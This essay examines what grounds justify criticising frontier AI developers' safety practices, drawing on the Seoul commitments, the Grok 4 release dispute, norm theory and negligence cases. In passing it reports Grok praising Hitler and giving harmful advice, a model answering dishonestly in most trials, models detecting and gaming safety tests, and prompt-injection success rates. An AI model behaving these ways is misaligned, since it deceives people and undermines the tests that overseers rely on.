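# On what grounds can an AI developer's safety practices be criticised, and what keeps such criticism from being arbitrary?

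## What does a criticism of safety practices claim, and when is it arbitrary?

Frontier developers are the few companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They decide largely for themselves how to test a model for dangerous abilities, what protections to put around it and how much to tell the public. Researchers, journalists, campaigners and rival companies criticise those decisions in words that range from "inadequate" to "reckless" and "dishonest". Such criticism needs a standard, and people disagree about which one to use. They also disagree about when a critic is applying a standard and when they simply dislike the company.

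### What developers do before a release

Before releasing a model, a frontier developer typically tests it for capabilities that could lead to severe harm. For biological weapons, testers may run an "uplift trial", which measures how much better novices perform a dangerous task with the model's help than without it. The developer then adds safeguards. Some, such as filters on questions and answers, limit what users can do with the model. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the filters. When it releases the model, the developer publishes a system card (also called a model card), which describes the model's testing, risks and safeguards.

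Developers usually base these steps on a safety framework, a published policy on how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. Most frameworks contain thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. OpenAI's framework has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches the High threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. At the Critical threshold, where a model could, for example, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI needs safeguards during development.

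*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research non-profit METR, compares twelve such policies. Nine have capability thresholds, nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Developers often rewrite these policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026, so a critic who accuses a company of breaking its framework has to say which version was in force.

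### The Seoul commitments

A commitment is a developer's public statement that it will do or refrain from something. The best-known set is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to them. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

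Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has three parts. First, signatories undertook to assess their models' risks before release, set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds. If no mitigation could do so, they would not develop or release the model. Second, they undertook to assign responsibility and resources for this work within the company. Third, they promised to be publicly transparent about how they did all this, except for information that would increase risk or was too commercially sensitive.

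The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices, which includes publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Critics can cite this item against a signatory that releases a model with no system card. But the item sets no deadline and requires no particular format, so a company could argue that a report some weeks after release satisfies it. The commitments are voluntary, and the text names no penalty and no body to rule on breaches. Some signatories did not keep even the plainest promise, which was to publish a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in a copy from December 2025, lists six that had not yet done so, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

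In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, nevertheless expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. A critic cannot make that judgement from a list of promises alone.

### The four parts of a criticism

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, release models of similar ability in the same week. Alder publishes a system card with its test results, a description of its safeguards and an admission that one safeguard failed in some trials. Birch publishes only an announcement and a price list, and a critic writes that Birch is reckless.

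That sentence has four parts: the conduct, the verdict, the standard, and the evidence that the conduct falls short of the standard. The conduct is releasing a model without a safety report, and the verdict is "reckless". The standard might be that a developer should publish its test results no later than the day of release. The evidence is easy to get, since anyone can look at Birch's website.

Disputes can go wrong when either side changes which conduct is at issue. If the critic goes on to say that Birch never tested its model, that is a claim about different conduct, and the missing report is only weak evidence for it, because Birch may have tested without reporting the results. The critic would need documents, statements from employees, or outside tests that found the safeguards missing. Birch can do the reverse by answering a complaint about the missing report with an assurance that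 it tested thoroughly. That may be true, but it doesn't address the complaint.

Auditors of public money use a similar scheme. Under the US Government Accountability Office's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits*, an auditor who reports a problem should set out, as far as the audit requires, the criteria (what ought to be the case), the condition (what is the case), the cause of the difference and its effect. The criteria may be laws, contracts, standards or defined business practices. Without criteria, nobody can tell from the condition whether anything is wrong.

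In a full-scale example from AI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They give a score for each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations and their reasoning, so a reader who disagrees can find the exact criterion or quotation to dispute. The totals run from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. The researchers graded only what companies wrote down, and they caution that documents may not reflect what a company does. A score of 8% is therefore evidence of a thin framework and only indirect evidence of careless testing.

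### Inadequate, or to blame?

Calling a company's conduct inadequate is saying that it falls short of a standard. Blaming the company adds the claim that it could have known this and could have done better. Criticism that makes both claims is condemnation, and it needs evidence for both. GAO's auditing rules make the same distinction. They list factors beyond the control of a programme's managers among the common causes of a shortfall, so an auditor can establish that a programme failed and still find nobody in it at fault.

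Stelling and colleagues mostly stay on the side of inadequacy. They allow that low scores may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. But they also report a number that bears on blame. A company that adopted every leading practice already present somewhere among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. It is hard to plead that a practice is impossible when a competitor has committed to it. (No company has committed to all of them at once, so the figure shows that each improvement is feasible and leaves some doubt about the whole package.)

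It is often harder to judge whether a company could have known that its safeguards were inadequate. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become more difficult because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer may therefore be blameless if it tests carefully but misses a dangerous capability and releases a model whose safeguards are too weak. Once the weakness of such tests is public knowledge, however, a developer that relies on them alone has less excuse, because it has chosen to take the risk.

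Birch might say it was too small to afford proper tests. That would explain why the tests are missing but wouldn't excuse the release, which Birch could have delayed.

### Four tests of arbitrariness

Most of the thinking about arbitrary judgement concerns rulers and judges. In 1689 John Locke contrasted government by "established standing Laws, promulgated and known to the People" with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". *The Rule of Law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interprets this as a complaint less about oppression than about unpredictability, because nobody knows what to rely on when the ruler makes up the rule as he goes along. The legal philosopher Endicott (2014), in *Arbitrariness*, defines arbitrariness more broadly as a lack of reason.

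This applies even to a critic, who has no police and no power to tax, because condemnation is addressed to others. People may like or dislike a company for no reason without wronging anyone, but a critic who condemns it wants customers, employees and legislators to treat it as being at fault. They can check whether it deserves that only if the critic has given them something to check. Four tests follow: whether the standard is stated, whether any company that did the same would get the same verdict, whether the target could have known the standard beforehand, and whether there is a reason for the standard to bind the target.

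A standard can be stated without being precise. Endicott's example is a British statute of 1977 under which certain clauses in consumer contracts are valid only if they are "fair and reasonable". The wording leaves judges a lot of discretion, but Endicott still thinks it was good law-making. "Publish enough for outsiders to check your main safety claims" is also a stated standard, even though people will argue about "enough", whereas "Everyone can see that Birch is reckless" states no standard. But Stelling and colleagues found that vague phrases in the frameworks, such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", make it difficult to determine whether a company has kept its word.

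Equal application means holding every company to the same standard, just as the law should be the same for everyone. If a third company, Cedar, also released a model without a report, a critic who condemned Birch but praised Cedar would need a good reason, for instance that Cedar's model is far weaker and could do little harm. Without such a reason, the critic is judging by something other than the standard. Unequal application can also be less obvious. Alder admitted that one of its safeguards sometimes failed, while nobody knows how Birch's safeguards perform. If a critic attacks Alder for the failure and passes over Birch, other companies will notice that Alder was punished for its candour.

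The first requirement on Jeremy Bentham's list for good laws, which Endicott reproduces, is that laws must exist before people form their expectations, and people must know them. A rule made after the event cannot have guided anyone's conduct. If a critic decides in June that reports should come out thirty days before a release, the critic may call Birch's March release inadequate by the new rule but cannot blame Birch for having broken it. Blame requires that Birch could have known the standard, but the standard need not have been written down. Endicott argues that a court may justly settle a dispute on a ground that was not yet part of the law at the time of the events. Similarly, a company hardly needs a published rule to know that it should not hide a serious danger from its users.

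The last test concerns authority. Endicott remarks that "Because I said so" may be all the justification a parent owes a child. A critic has no such authority over Birch, and has to give a reason why the standard applies to it. If Birch signed the Seoul commitments, its signature is a reason. If it did not, the critic has to find another, perhaps a statute that covers Birch or the risk to people who never agreed to it. Birch does not have to follow a rule just because Alder has it in its own framework.

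### Wrong without being arbitrary

A criticism can pass all four tests and still be mistaken. Suppose a rating group announces in January that it will condemn any frontier developer whose system card is shorter than a hundred pages, because short reports tend to leave out test results that the public needs to judge a risk it has to bear. The following year, Birch publishes eighty excellent pages and Alder publishes three hundred pages of padding, and the group condemns Birch. The group stated its standard, gave notice of it, applied it to every company and offered a reason for it. But the standard was a bad one, because length is a poor measure of safety.

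The last test demands a reason that others can examine and dispute. Whether that reason is good enough is a separate and usually more important question, so a bad standard can still pass the test. Endicott's main argument is against treating a bad standard as one with no real reason behind it. In 2012 the Supreme Court of India held that the government had acted arbitrarily when it gave out mobile phone spectrum on a first-come, first-served basis, because an auction would have served the public better. The Supreme Court of Canada had reasoned in much the same way about the government's decision to end the legal exemption for Insite, a Vancouver clinic where people could use illegal drugs under supervision. Endicott objects that both courts called a decision arbitrary because another would have been better. By that logic every policy mistake is arbitrary, and the word no longer picks out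 anything in particular.

Legal philosophers have long pointed out that a law can be well drafted and evenly applied and still be terribly unjust. Their usual examples are slave law in the United States and apartheid law in South Africa. Lon Fuller, writing in 1958, hoped for some connection between good form and good content, because he thought that even perverted regimes hesitate to write their cruelties into law. His critic H. L. A. Hart answered that formal principles are only as moral as the enterprise they serve. In AI, a bad standard that is applied consistently may well be too lenient. For example, a critic who asks each developer to do only what all of them already do will treat them equally but never find fault with any of them.

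Arbitrary criticism can still be true. Someone who attacks Birch out of dislike for its founder may be right that its safeguards are poor, but nobody could learn that from the attack. The four tests show whether a criticism deserves an answer. Whether it is correct depends on the evidence and on the standard it relies on.

There are five main candidates for that standard. The first is industry norms, the practices that developers generally follow and treat as something they ought to follow. Critics of xAI appealed to these in 2025. The second is a standard from outside the AI industry, such as the practice of aviation, nuclear power and other hazardous industries, or the legal notion of reasonable care. The third is the company's own promises. The fourth is the law, which applies to the companies it covers whether or not they agree with it. The fifth is the danger itself, which may be enough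 to condemn a practice regardless of what other companies do, what anyone has promised or what the law requires.

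## Does departing from industry norms justify condemnation?

On 9 July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 without a system card. A day earlier, a previous version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Within eight days of the release, safety researchers at two rival developers had publicly condemned xAI, both citing what the rest of the industry does.

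### The dispute over Grok 4

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible" in a thread on X that the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *AI #125*. Barak wrote that he had not wanted to comment on a competitor and that he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers. He pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish at least a model card with some evaluations, but he could find no system card from xAI and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He thought it unclear whether xAI had done any safety training, since the model gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. He also objected to a "companion mode" that in his view amplified emotional dependence.

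Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's launch of Grok "reckless" and a break with "industry best practices followed by other major AI labs". Al-Sibai quotes his post in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*. Marks conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had problems with their own releases, but wrote that they at least did something to assess safety before deployment and documented what they found, while xAI did not.

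That last claim went further than his evidence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied on X that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, though he gave no results. xAI did not answer when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed or would appear. It did explain two faults that users had noticed. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had searched the internet and found the MechaHitler meme, and when asked for its opinion, it had looked up Musk's. xAI changed the model's prompts and published the changes. By mid-July, anyone could see that xAI had issued no safety report, but hardly anyone outside the company knew what it had tested. Marks was therefore right that the documents were missing but was guessing about the tests, while Barak kept closer to what he could see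 by calling the safety training only "unclear".

### What xAI published afterwards

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) bears the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. On the same day xAI (2025) updated its safety framework. The most striking results in the card concern biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures skill in troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, the version of Grok 4 in xAI's consumer apps got 71% of the questions right, against 22% for human experts. xAI named biology as its area of highest concern and reported that it had put filters on questions about biological and chemical weapons, without giving the date on which it installed them. In July Marks had wondered whether xAI's tests would seem to call for additional safeguards. By the company's own account they did, and for six weeks the public could not learn this from xAI.

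The Grok 4 card does not show what xAI tested before the launch, because it reports results for the versions "now available to our customers", which may differ from the ones released in July. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes the testing before Grok 4.1's release as "largely similar" to the testing in the Grok 4 card. This fits Hendrycks's account but hardly confirms it.

xAI has since published cards routinely. The Grok 4.1 card and the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) have the same dates as the releases they cover. For the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), outside testers had access to an early version of the model, and xAI based its audit of the model's behaviour on Petri, a tool from Anthropic researchers.

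The cards have also supplied critics with material. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that a small coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, gave dishonest answers in 71.9% of cases on a test for which xAI's own framework set a limit of 50%. xAI released it anyway, on the ground that few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. And anyone who lays the Grok 4 and Grok 4.20 cards side by side will find that attacks hidden in the material an AI agent reads succeeded 2% of the time against the older model and 33% against the newer one. (The test conditions may have differed. xAI did not print the older figure next to the newer one.)

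SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) states that its primary purpose is to detail what the model can do, and its later sections cover safety. Five days after the first version, the company issued a revision that corrected results on several tests, including those for self-harm and honesty. The company's announcement of its next model, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), has two paragraphs on safety.

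### Was there a norm to break?

Companies can all do the same thing without anyone thinking they must. For instance, frontier developers nearly always announce a model with a chart of benchmark scores, but nobody would call a developer irresponsible for leaving it out.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart distinguished a group's habits from its rules. If members habitually go to the cinema on Saturday nights, one who stays at home has done nothing that calls for criticism. If the group has a rule that men take off their hats in church, the others will criticise a man who keeps his on and regard his lapse as a good reason for doing so. For a rule to exist, at least some members must treat the behaviour as a standard for judging everyone in the group, including themselves. Hart called this the internal aspect of a rule.

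Before July 2025, AI companies did not always publish safety reports when they released models. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published its system card in August, twelve weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card. If the supposed norm was to publish a full report on the day of release, two of the companies Barak held up as examples, Google and his own employer, OpenAI, had broken it within the previous fifteen months.

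The companies' responses when challenged are better evidence of a norm than their punctuality. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so needed no separate card. Google explained that its release was experimental. Both were claiming an exception, which makes sense only if there is a rule and not just a habit. OpenAI had also included a summary of its risk ratings in the GPT-4o launch announcement, so readers had the main conclusion on the first day and waited twelve weeks for the details. Hendrycks's reply on behalf of xAI partly fits this pattern, because he called the allegation false rather than saying that xAI had no obligation to run tests. But he was defending xAI's testing, so his reply is weaker evidence that anyone at xAI accepted a duty to publish.

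Cristina Bicchieri's account, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), is more demanding. A social norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it and may punish them if they don't. A person who would follow the rule whatever anybody else did is acting on a personal moral conviction, and for that person the rule is not a social norm. If Anthropic would publish system cards even in an industry where no one else did, its cards are no evidence of a norm in Bicchieri's sense. It is hard to know from outside whether it would. OpenAI has put a conditional preference about a related practice in writing. In its safety framework of April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

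Bicchieri's theory also implies that such norms are fragile. Each time a departure goes unanswered, everyone expects fewer others to comply and becomes less willing to comply themselves. Someone who wants the practice to survive therefore has a reason to object early, even if a company's missing report has not yet hurt anyone.

In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argue instead that a norm consists of attitudes. A significant proportion of a group must think that members ought to do something, and a significant proportion must know that the others think so. The group need not do it. A town can have a norm against cheating on taxes even if most residents cheat, provided they disapprove of it and know that their neighbours do too. On this view, the late and missing model cards of 2024 and 2025 matter little, and whether a norm existed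 depends on who thought developers ought to publish them. Safety researchers plainly did. So did people with no stake in a rival company, such as the software developer Willison (2025), who complained at the time that Grok 4 "isn't even accompanied by a model card". The word "even" implies that a card is the minimum. The attitudes of executives, who decide whether to publish a card, are harder to establish, since Barak and Marks posted as individuals.

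By July 2025, industry practice and attitudes both supported a modest norm that a developer releasing a flagship model should publish some account of its safety tests at or reasonably near launch. No settled norm fixed a deadline, a length or a list of tests. xAI eventually published a model card for Grok 4 six weeks after launch, half of OpenAI's delay with GPT-4o, so a critic who condemned xAI for the delay alone would have had to condemn OpenAI too. But in mid-July critics could not have known that a card was coming. xAI had released Grok 3 in February without one, still had not published it five months later, and would not tell a reporter whether Grok 4 would get one. It had published no summary of results either. On that evidence, the critics were right that xAI had departed from the norm.

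### What the norm adds to the criticism

xAI's departure from industry norms does not by itself show that it deserved blame, because a company can have a good reason to depart from a norm, and the norm may be pointless. A norm can still support criticism in several ways, though they did not all apply equally well to Grok 4.

Most plainly, an industry norm proves that a practice is feasible. It is stronger proof than a single competitor's promise because several companies with different budgets have kept up the practice release after release. xAI removed any remaining doubt when it produced a model card in August, since most of the tests in it were public benchmarks that any developer could have run in June.

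Knowing what is feasible also helps in assigning blame. In a post that thezvi reproduces, Sarah Constantin asked whether Grok called itself MechaHitler because xAI was careless, which would put xAI at fault, or because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a model won't do such things, which would be a problem for the whole field. Comparing xAI with other developers is one way to tell. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism, so xAI's looser approach must have played a part. His argument is good if the premise is true, though he offered it as an observation, not as the result of a controlled test.

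A norm can also give a company fair notice. xAI could hardly have been surprised that people expected a report, because it had signed the Seoul commitments, and journalists and researchers had criticised Google and OpenAI that spring for late or missing cards. (It had not joined the earlier White House commitments of July 2023, in which, as Nolan describes, several companies promised reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art.) A norm gives notice only of what it covers. xAI knew that it should publish something, but no one had told it that six weeks was too long.

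A developer can also be blamed for departing from a norm that other people rely on, and this ground for blame is common outside AI. A driver who enters a junction on a green light relies on cross traffic to stop, which is much of what makes running a red light wrong. If customers, researchers and officials have come to assume that a developer checks for dangerous abilities and reports what it finds, they may skip their own checks. This ground is weak for Grok 4, because a missing card is conspicuous and tends to put people on their guard, as it did Barak and Marks within days. The largest customers also didn't have to depend on xAI. Microsoft, which sells the model through its Azure cloud service, reports on its catalogue page, *Grok 4*, that its own evaluations found the model "less aligned" than others it offers there, with a higher risk of harmful content. The page refers readers to xAI's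 card for more information. Smaller customers, who can't run such evaluations, have to rely on documents like that card. They would have a much stronger complaint against a developer whose card was false than against one that had no card.

Departing from industry norms can also be unfair to competitors. Safety work takes time. In the same month, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was delaying a model with downloadable weights to run additional safety tests, and that he did not know how long they would take. If Hendrycks was right, xAI had also done testing and had avoided only the burden of reporting it. But writing up results takes work, and publishing them gives critics something to quote, as xAI found with the 71.9%. A company that withholds its results avoids this burden while its competitors accept it.

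Departing from a norm may wrong the competitors who follow it. Hart argued in a 1955 paper that when people restrict their own freedom under common rules, they have a right to similar restraint from those who benefit. Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that merely receiving a benefit creates no debt. If your neighbours set up a public address system and broadcast entertainment every day, you don't owe them a day's work at the microphone because you have enjoyed listening from your window. Nozick's reply would apply to xAI if all it had gained was general public confidence in AI. But xAI also used its rivals' published work. The persuasion test in its Grok 4 card comes from OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, o1, and the test for sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) comes from researchers at Anthropic. A company that uses what its rivals disclose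 has less ground for disclosing nothing. This gives the rivals a grievance, but not the public, which isn't competing with xAI.

A norm can support a condemnation only if there is some reason for the norm. A critic who appeals only to the norm of publishing system cards can be told that the cards are a ritual, and that a company can fill forty pages with test scores and still be unprepared for a dangerous model. Barak argued that everyday failures and catastrophic ones call on the same "muscles": testing models, being open about the results, researching remedies and watching what happens after release. In his view, an industry that doesn't exercise them now will be unready for larger risks. Practice on small risks may not carry over to large ones, but his argument does give a reason for the norm.

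A developer that departs from a safety norm could be held to the same rule as companies listed in London. Since the 1990s, those companies have had to comply with a code of good governance or explain why they do not. A departure creates a duty to explain, but isn't in itself a fault. xAI could have said in July that it needed a few more weeks, or that publishing its biology results would help terrorists, and observers could then have judged that explanation. xAI said nothing, even when asked, so it is reasonable to call it irresponsible about disclosure. "Reckless" is harder to defend, because it suggests that xAI knowingly ran a serious risk, and a missing model card is only weak evidence of that.

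### Who belongs to the community?

A company accused of breaking a group's norm can always reply that it never joined the group. The business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee set out the conditions under which a business community's norms bind its members, most fully in *Ties That Bind* (1999). They define a community as a self-defined group whose members interact over shared tasks, values or goals and which can set its own norms. For a norm to bind, most members must approve of complying with it and disapprove of departing from it, and well over half must comply. Members must be free to speak against the norm and to leave the community. Finally, the norm must be compatible with what Donaldson and Dunfee call hypernorms, moral principles so basic that they apply to every community. An agreement among developers to conceal accidents would fail this last condition even if they all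 kept it.

The duty to publish safety results easily passes most of this test. It conflicts with no basic moral principle as long as developers may withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. xAI also had the chance to object, since it could have argued publicly against system cards at any time and Musk has always had an audience.

The condition that members be free to leave is hard to apply to frontier developers. An accountant who dislikes one firm's norms can move to another firm, but a frontier developer has no comparable industry to join. It could leave only by giving up frontier models or by declaring that it no longer accepts the norm. If a declaration were enough, the norm would bind only developers that chose to follow it, and people whom a dangerous model might hurt would lose their protection whenever a company found the norm inconvenient. Donaldson and Dunfee partly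 anticipated this problem by letting a community's own norms govern dealings within it only when those dealings do no significant harm to outsiders. The risks of frontier models fall mostly on outsiders. Consent can therefore explain why xAI owed something to its fellow developers, but its obligations to everyone else must have another source, such as the danger the models pose.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that AI developers form the right kind of community. He finds that AI development lacks four things that medicine has. First, doctors share the aim of keeping patients healthy and owe patients a duty of loyalty, whereas AI companies and their employees owe theirs to shareholders. Second, the medical profession has debated for centuries what makes a good doctor, and has revised its codes after disasters such as the Nazi experiments and the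 Tuskegee syphilis study. Third, it has ethics committees, licensing boards and other institutions that help put principles into everyday practice. Fourth, it can punish its members. A doctor can lose the right to practise, but a software engineer expelled from a professional association can go on writing software. Mittelstadt concludes that agreement on principles such as fairness hides deep disagreements, and that companies can sign up to them without giving anything up.

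The last of the four matters most in the case of Grok 4. No body could demand a card from xAI or penalise it for having none, so critics could only embarrass it. Mittelstadt warns that fear for reputation works only while the public is paying attention. xAI did publish a card after the criticism, but European Union obligations for developers of general-purpose models had also come into force on 2 August, and xAI noted in the card that the versions it had tested were available there, so embarrassment may have had little influence. The later cards are no better evidence of conscience. xAI (2025) presents its framework of 31 December as compliant with California's new transparency law for frontier developers, and a company can publish to comply with a statute without thinking that it owes its peers anything.

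The rest of Mittelstadt's argument is a weaker objection to criticism based on industry norms. He was writing about broad principles across the whole of AI, from insurance to criminal sentencing, and his main complaint is that words like "fairness" are too vague to guide anyone. A handful of companies that build similar products, hire from the same pool of researchers and run the same tests are a much narrower group, and people can tell whether a company has published a system card without agreeing on a theory of justice. Norms can also exist without a formal profession, as they did among sailors and merchants long before anyone licensed them. The history of medicine suggests that norms can grow out of scandals, so an episode like the one in July 2025 may be an early stage of the process that Mittelstadt finds lacking. He also recommends moving from the ethics of individual professionals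 to the ethics of organisations, as Barak did in his post when he praised xAI's engineers but condemned the company's handling of safety.

Critics of xAI cannot claim that AI industry norms have the same authority as medical standards. The medical profession has promised loyalty to patients, so a surgeon who ignores its standards betrays the patient. xAI ignored a recent practice of competing firms, which is a less serious charge.

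Whether an industry norm exists can depend on whether Chinese developers count as part of the community. Al-Sibai has Barak listing DeepSeek among the companies that customarily publish cards, but Barak's thread named only the four American-owned ones. He mentioned DeepSeek in a different comparison, noting that its R1 model at least sometimes required a trick to produce harmful answers and that the company had released the weights. Of five American frontier developers in July 2025, four published safety evaluations for their main models. Including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, whose reports at that time contained little or nothing on dangerous capabilities, makes the figure four out of nine. That falls short of Donaldson and Dunfee's requirement that well over half comply, so on this count there is no worldwide norm to break.

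Since August 2023, however, China has required any company offering a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion there to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The assessments deal largely with illegal and politically sensitive content, and they go to officials, not to the public. A Chinese developer that has satisfied its regulator and publishes no system card is following the practice of its own community. That practice is arguably worse than the American one, because outsiders learn nothing about risks that cross borders, such as biological weapons. But this argument rests on the danger and would be just as strong if the American norm didn't exist. Zhipu is an exception because it signed the Seoul commitments and so took on a duty that its domestic competitors had not.

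Open weights complicate the comparison further because anyone with enough computing power can test DeepSeek's models directly, which makes up for some of what the company does not disclose. But released weights cannot be recalled, as Altman noted when he delayed OpenAI's own open model. xAI could use neither defence for Grok 4, because it kept the weights private and, in July 2025, no domestic regulator required it to submit its tests.

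## What if the whole industry's practice is too lax?

A critic can't rely on industry norms if every frontier developer tests its models too little. Courts often face this problem, because defendants in negligence cases argue that everyone in their trade does the same. Lawyers call a trade's usual practice its "custom". "Reasonable care" is the level of precaution the law requires of anyone whose conduct may foreseeably harm others. The best-known American decision on how custom relates to reasonable care is about two tugboats.

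### The tugs without radios

In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T. J. Hooper* were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. Around midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next morning, and the last barge of each tow eventually sank off New Jersey, though the crews survived. The government weather station at Arlington had broadcast two forecasts on the 8th, and the evening one predicted strong winds. Neither master heard it, because each relied on his own radio, which was broken. Another master on the same route had taken shelter after receiving the morning forecast and seeing his barometer fall slightly. Three more tows had followed him in.

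At the trial, as Justia's *The T.J. Hooper* (1931) reports, the tugs' owner insisted that neither the weather nor the barometer had looked unfavourable until the tows were far beyond the Breakwater. Judging by the sky alone, that was fair enough, so the case turned on the radios. OpenCasebook's *Supplemental Chapters* reprints the appeal judgment by Learned Hand. He found that only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left the matter to their crews. Hand accepted that what is usual is mostly also prudent, but he denied that a trade can set its own test, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. Courts must decide in the end what care requires, and some precautions are so important that nobody may omit them even if everybody does. He held the tugs liable. (The barges' owner shared the blame, because the pumps had failed and sound barges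 would probably have survived the gale.)

The facts supported this conclusion unusually well. A suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if maintained. A tug towing half a mile of heavy barges can hardly manoeuvre, so it needs early warning of bad weather more than other ships do, and a radio was the master's only way to get it. The master of the *Montrose* testified that he would have put into port if he had received such a forecast.

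Hand also had a narrower ground. Some tugs carried radios and some did not, so the owner could not plead a settled custom, and Hand could side with those who had thought a radio necessary and call the others "too slack". The trial judge had gone further and found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs, though Hand did not count sets that the masters had bought themselves. The most famous judgment against a lagging trade therefore concerned a trade in which many people already took the precaution. Later courts have still relied on the broad principle. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932) counts 381 citations by 89 courts, in disputes over an oil spill, a train derailment and tobacco, among other things.

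Courts examine custom just as closely when it counts against a defendant. In 1976 a bathtub door of ordinary glass shattered and badly cut Vincent Trimarco, a tenant in New York. Landlords there had for years used safety glass when replacing such doors. New York's highest court held in 1982 that this custom was strong evidence against his landlord, because it showed that the precaution was practicable and that the landlord could have learned of it. But the jury still had to decide whether the custom itself was reasonable. Critics of AI companies should be similarly consistent, so anyone who treats industry practice as decisive against xAI cannot dismiss it when Anthropic or OpenAI cites it in its defence.

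### Why courts defer to doctors

English courts have deferred far more to doctors. In 1954 John Bolam fractured his hip sockets during electroconvulsive therapy, after his hospital had given him no relaxant drug and had hardly restrained him. Relaxants prevented fractures but carried a small risk of death, and psychiatrists disagreed about using them. At the trial in 1957, the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital. This "Bolam test" protects a doctor even when his practice is not the custom of the profession, as long as a respectable minority accepts it.

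Forty years later the House of Lords set a limit. The case concerned Patrick Bolitho, a two-year-old who suffered catastrophic brain damage in hospital in 1984 when his breathing failed and his heart stopped. The doctor responsible had not come when a nurse called her. She said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and expert witnesses disagreed about whether that would have been acceptable. isurv's *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* quotes Lord Browne-Wilkinson's ruling that a doctor can be negligent despite supporting expert opinion if the judge is not satisfied that the opinion is reasonable or responsible. The experts must have weighed risks against benefits and reached a conclusion that stands up to logic. He expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely, and Patrick's family lost.

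One of his precedents came from Hong Kong, where a buyer's solicitor routinely handed over the purchase money in return for a promise that the deeds would follow. One seller's solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council held the practice negligent, although it was common there, because the danger was obvious and easy to avoid. In the United States, the Supreme Court of Washington was just as strict with eye doctors in *Helling v. Carey* (1974), which Go Syfert mentions among the related cases. It found doctors negligent for not giving a patient under 40 a routine pressure test for glaucoma. Their profession did not require the test at that age, but it was cheap and harmless.

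Expertise is only part of the reason doctors usually get more deference than tug owners. Towing barges takes skill too, and Hand respected it. Once the gale had begun, he treated the masters' decision to press on or turn back as final unless it was plainly wrong. But he refused to leave the choice of equipment to the trade. That choice took no seamanship, and an owner who saved the price of a radio was risking other people's coal and barges. In Bolam's case, both choices carried a medical risk, and the same patient would have suffered from a mistake in either direction.

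Doctors also answer to their own profession, while AI engineers, as Mittelstadt noted, do not. The legal scholars Hurwitz and Lu (2026) point out in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that courts apply the professional standard mostly to members of self-regulating professions. They think judges may be less willing to presume that AI companies act reasonably because AI has no such profession.

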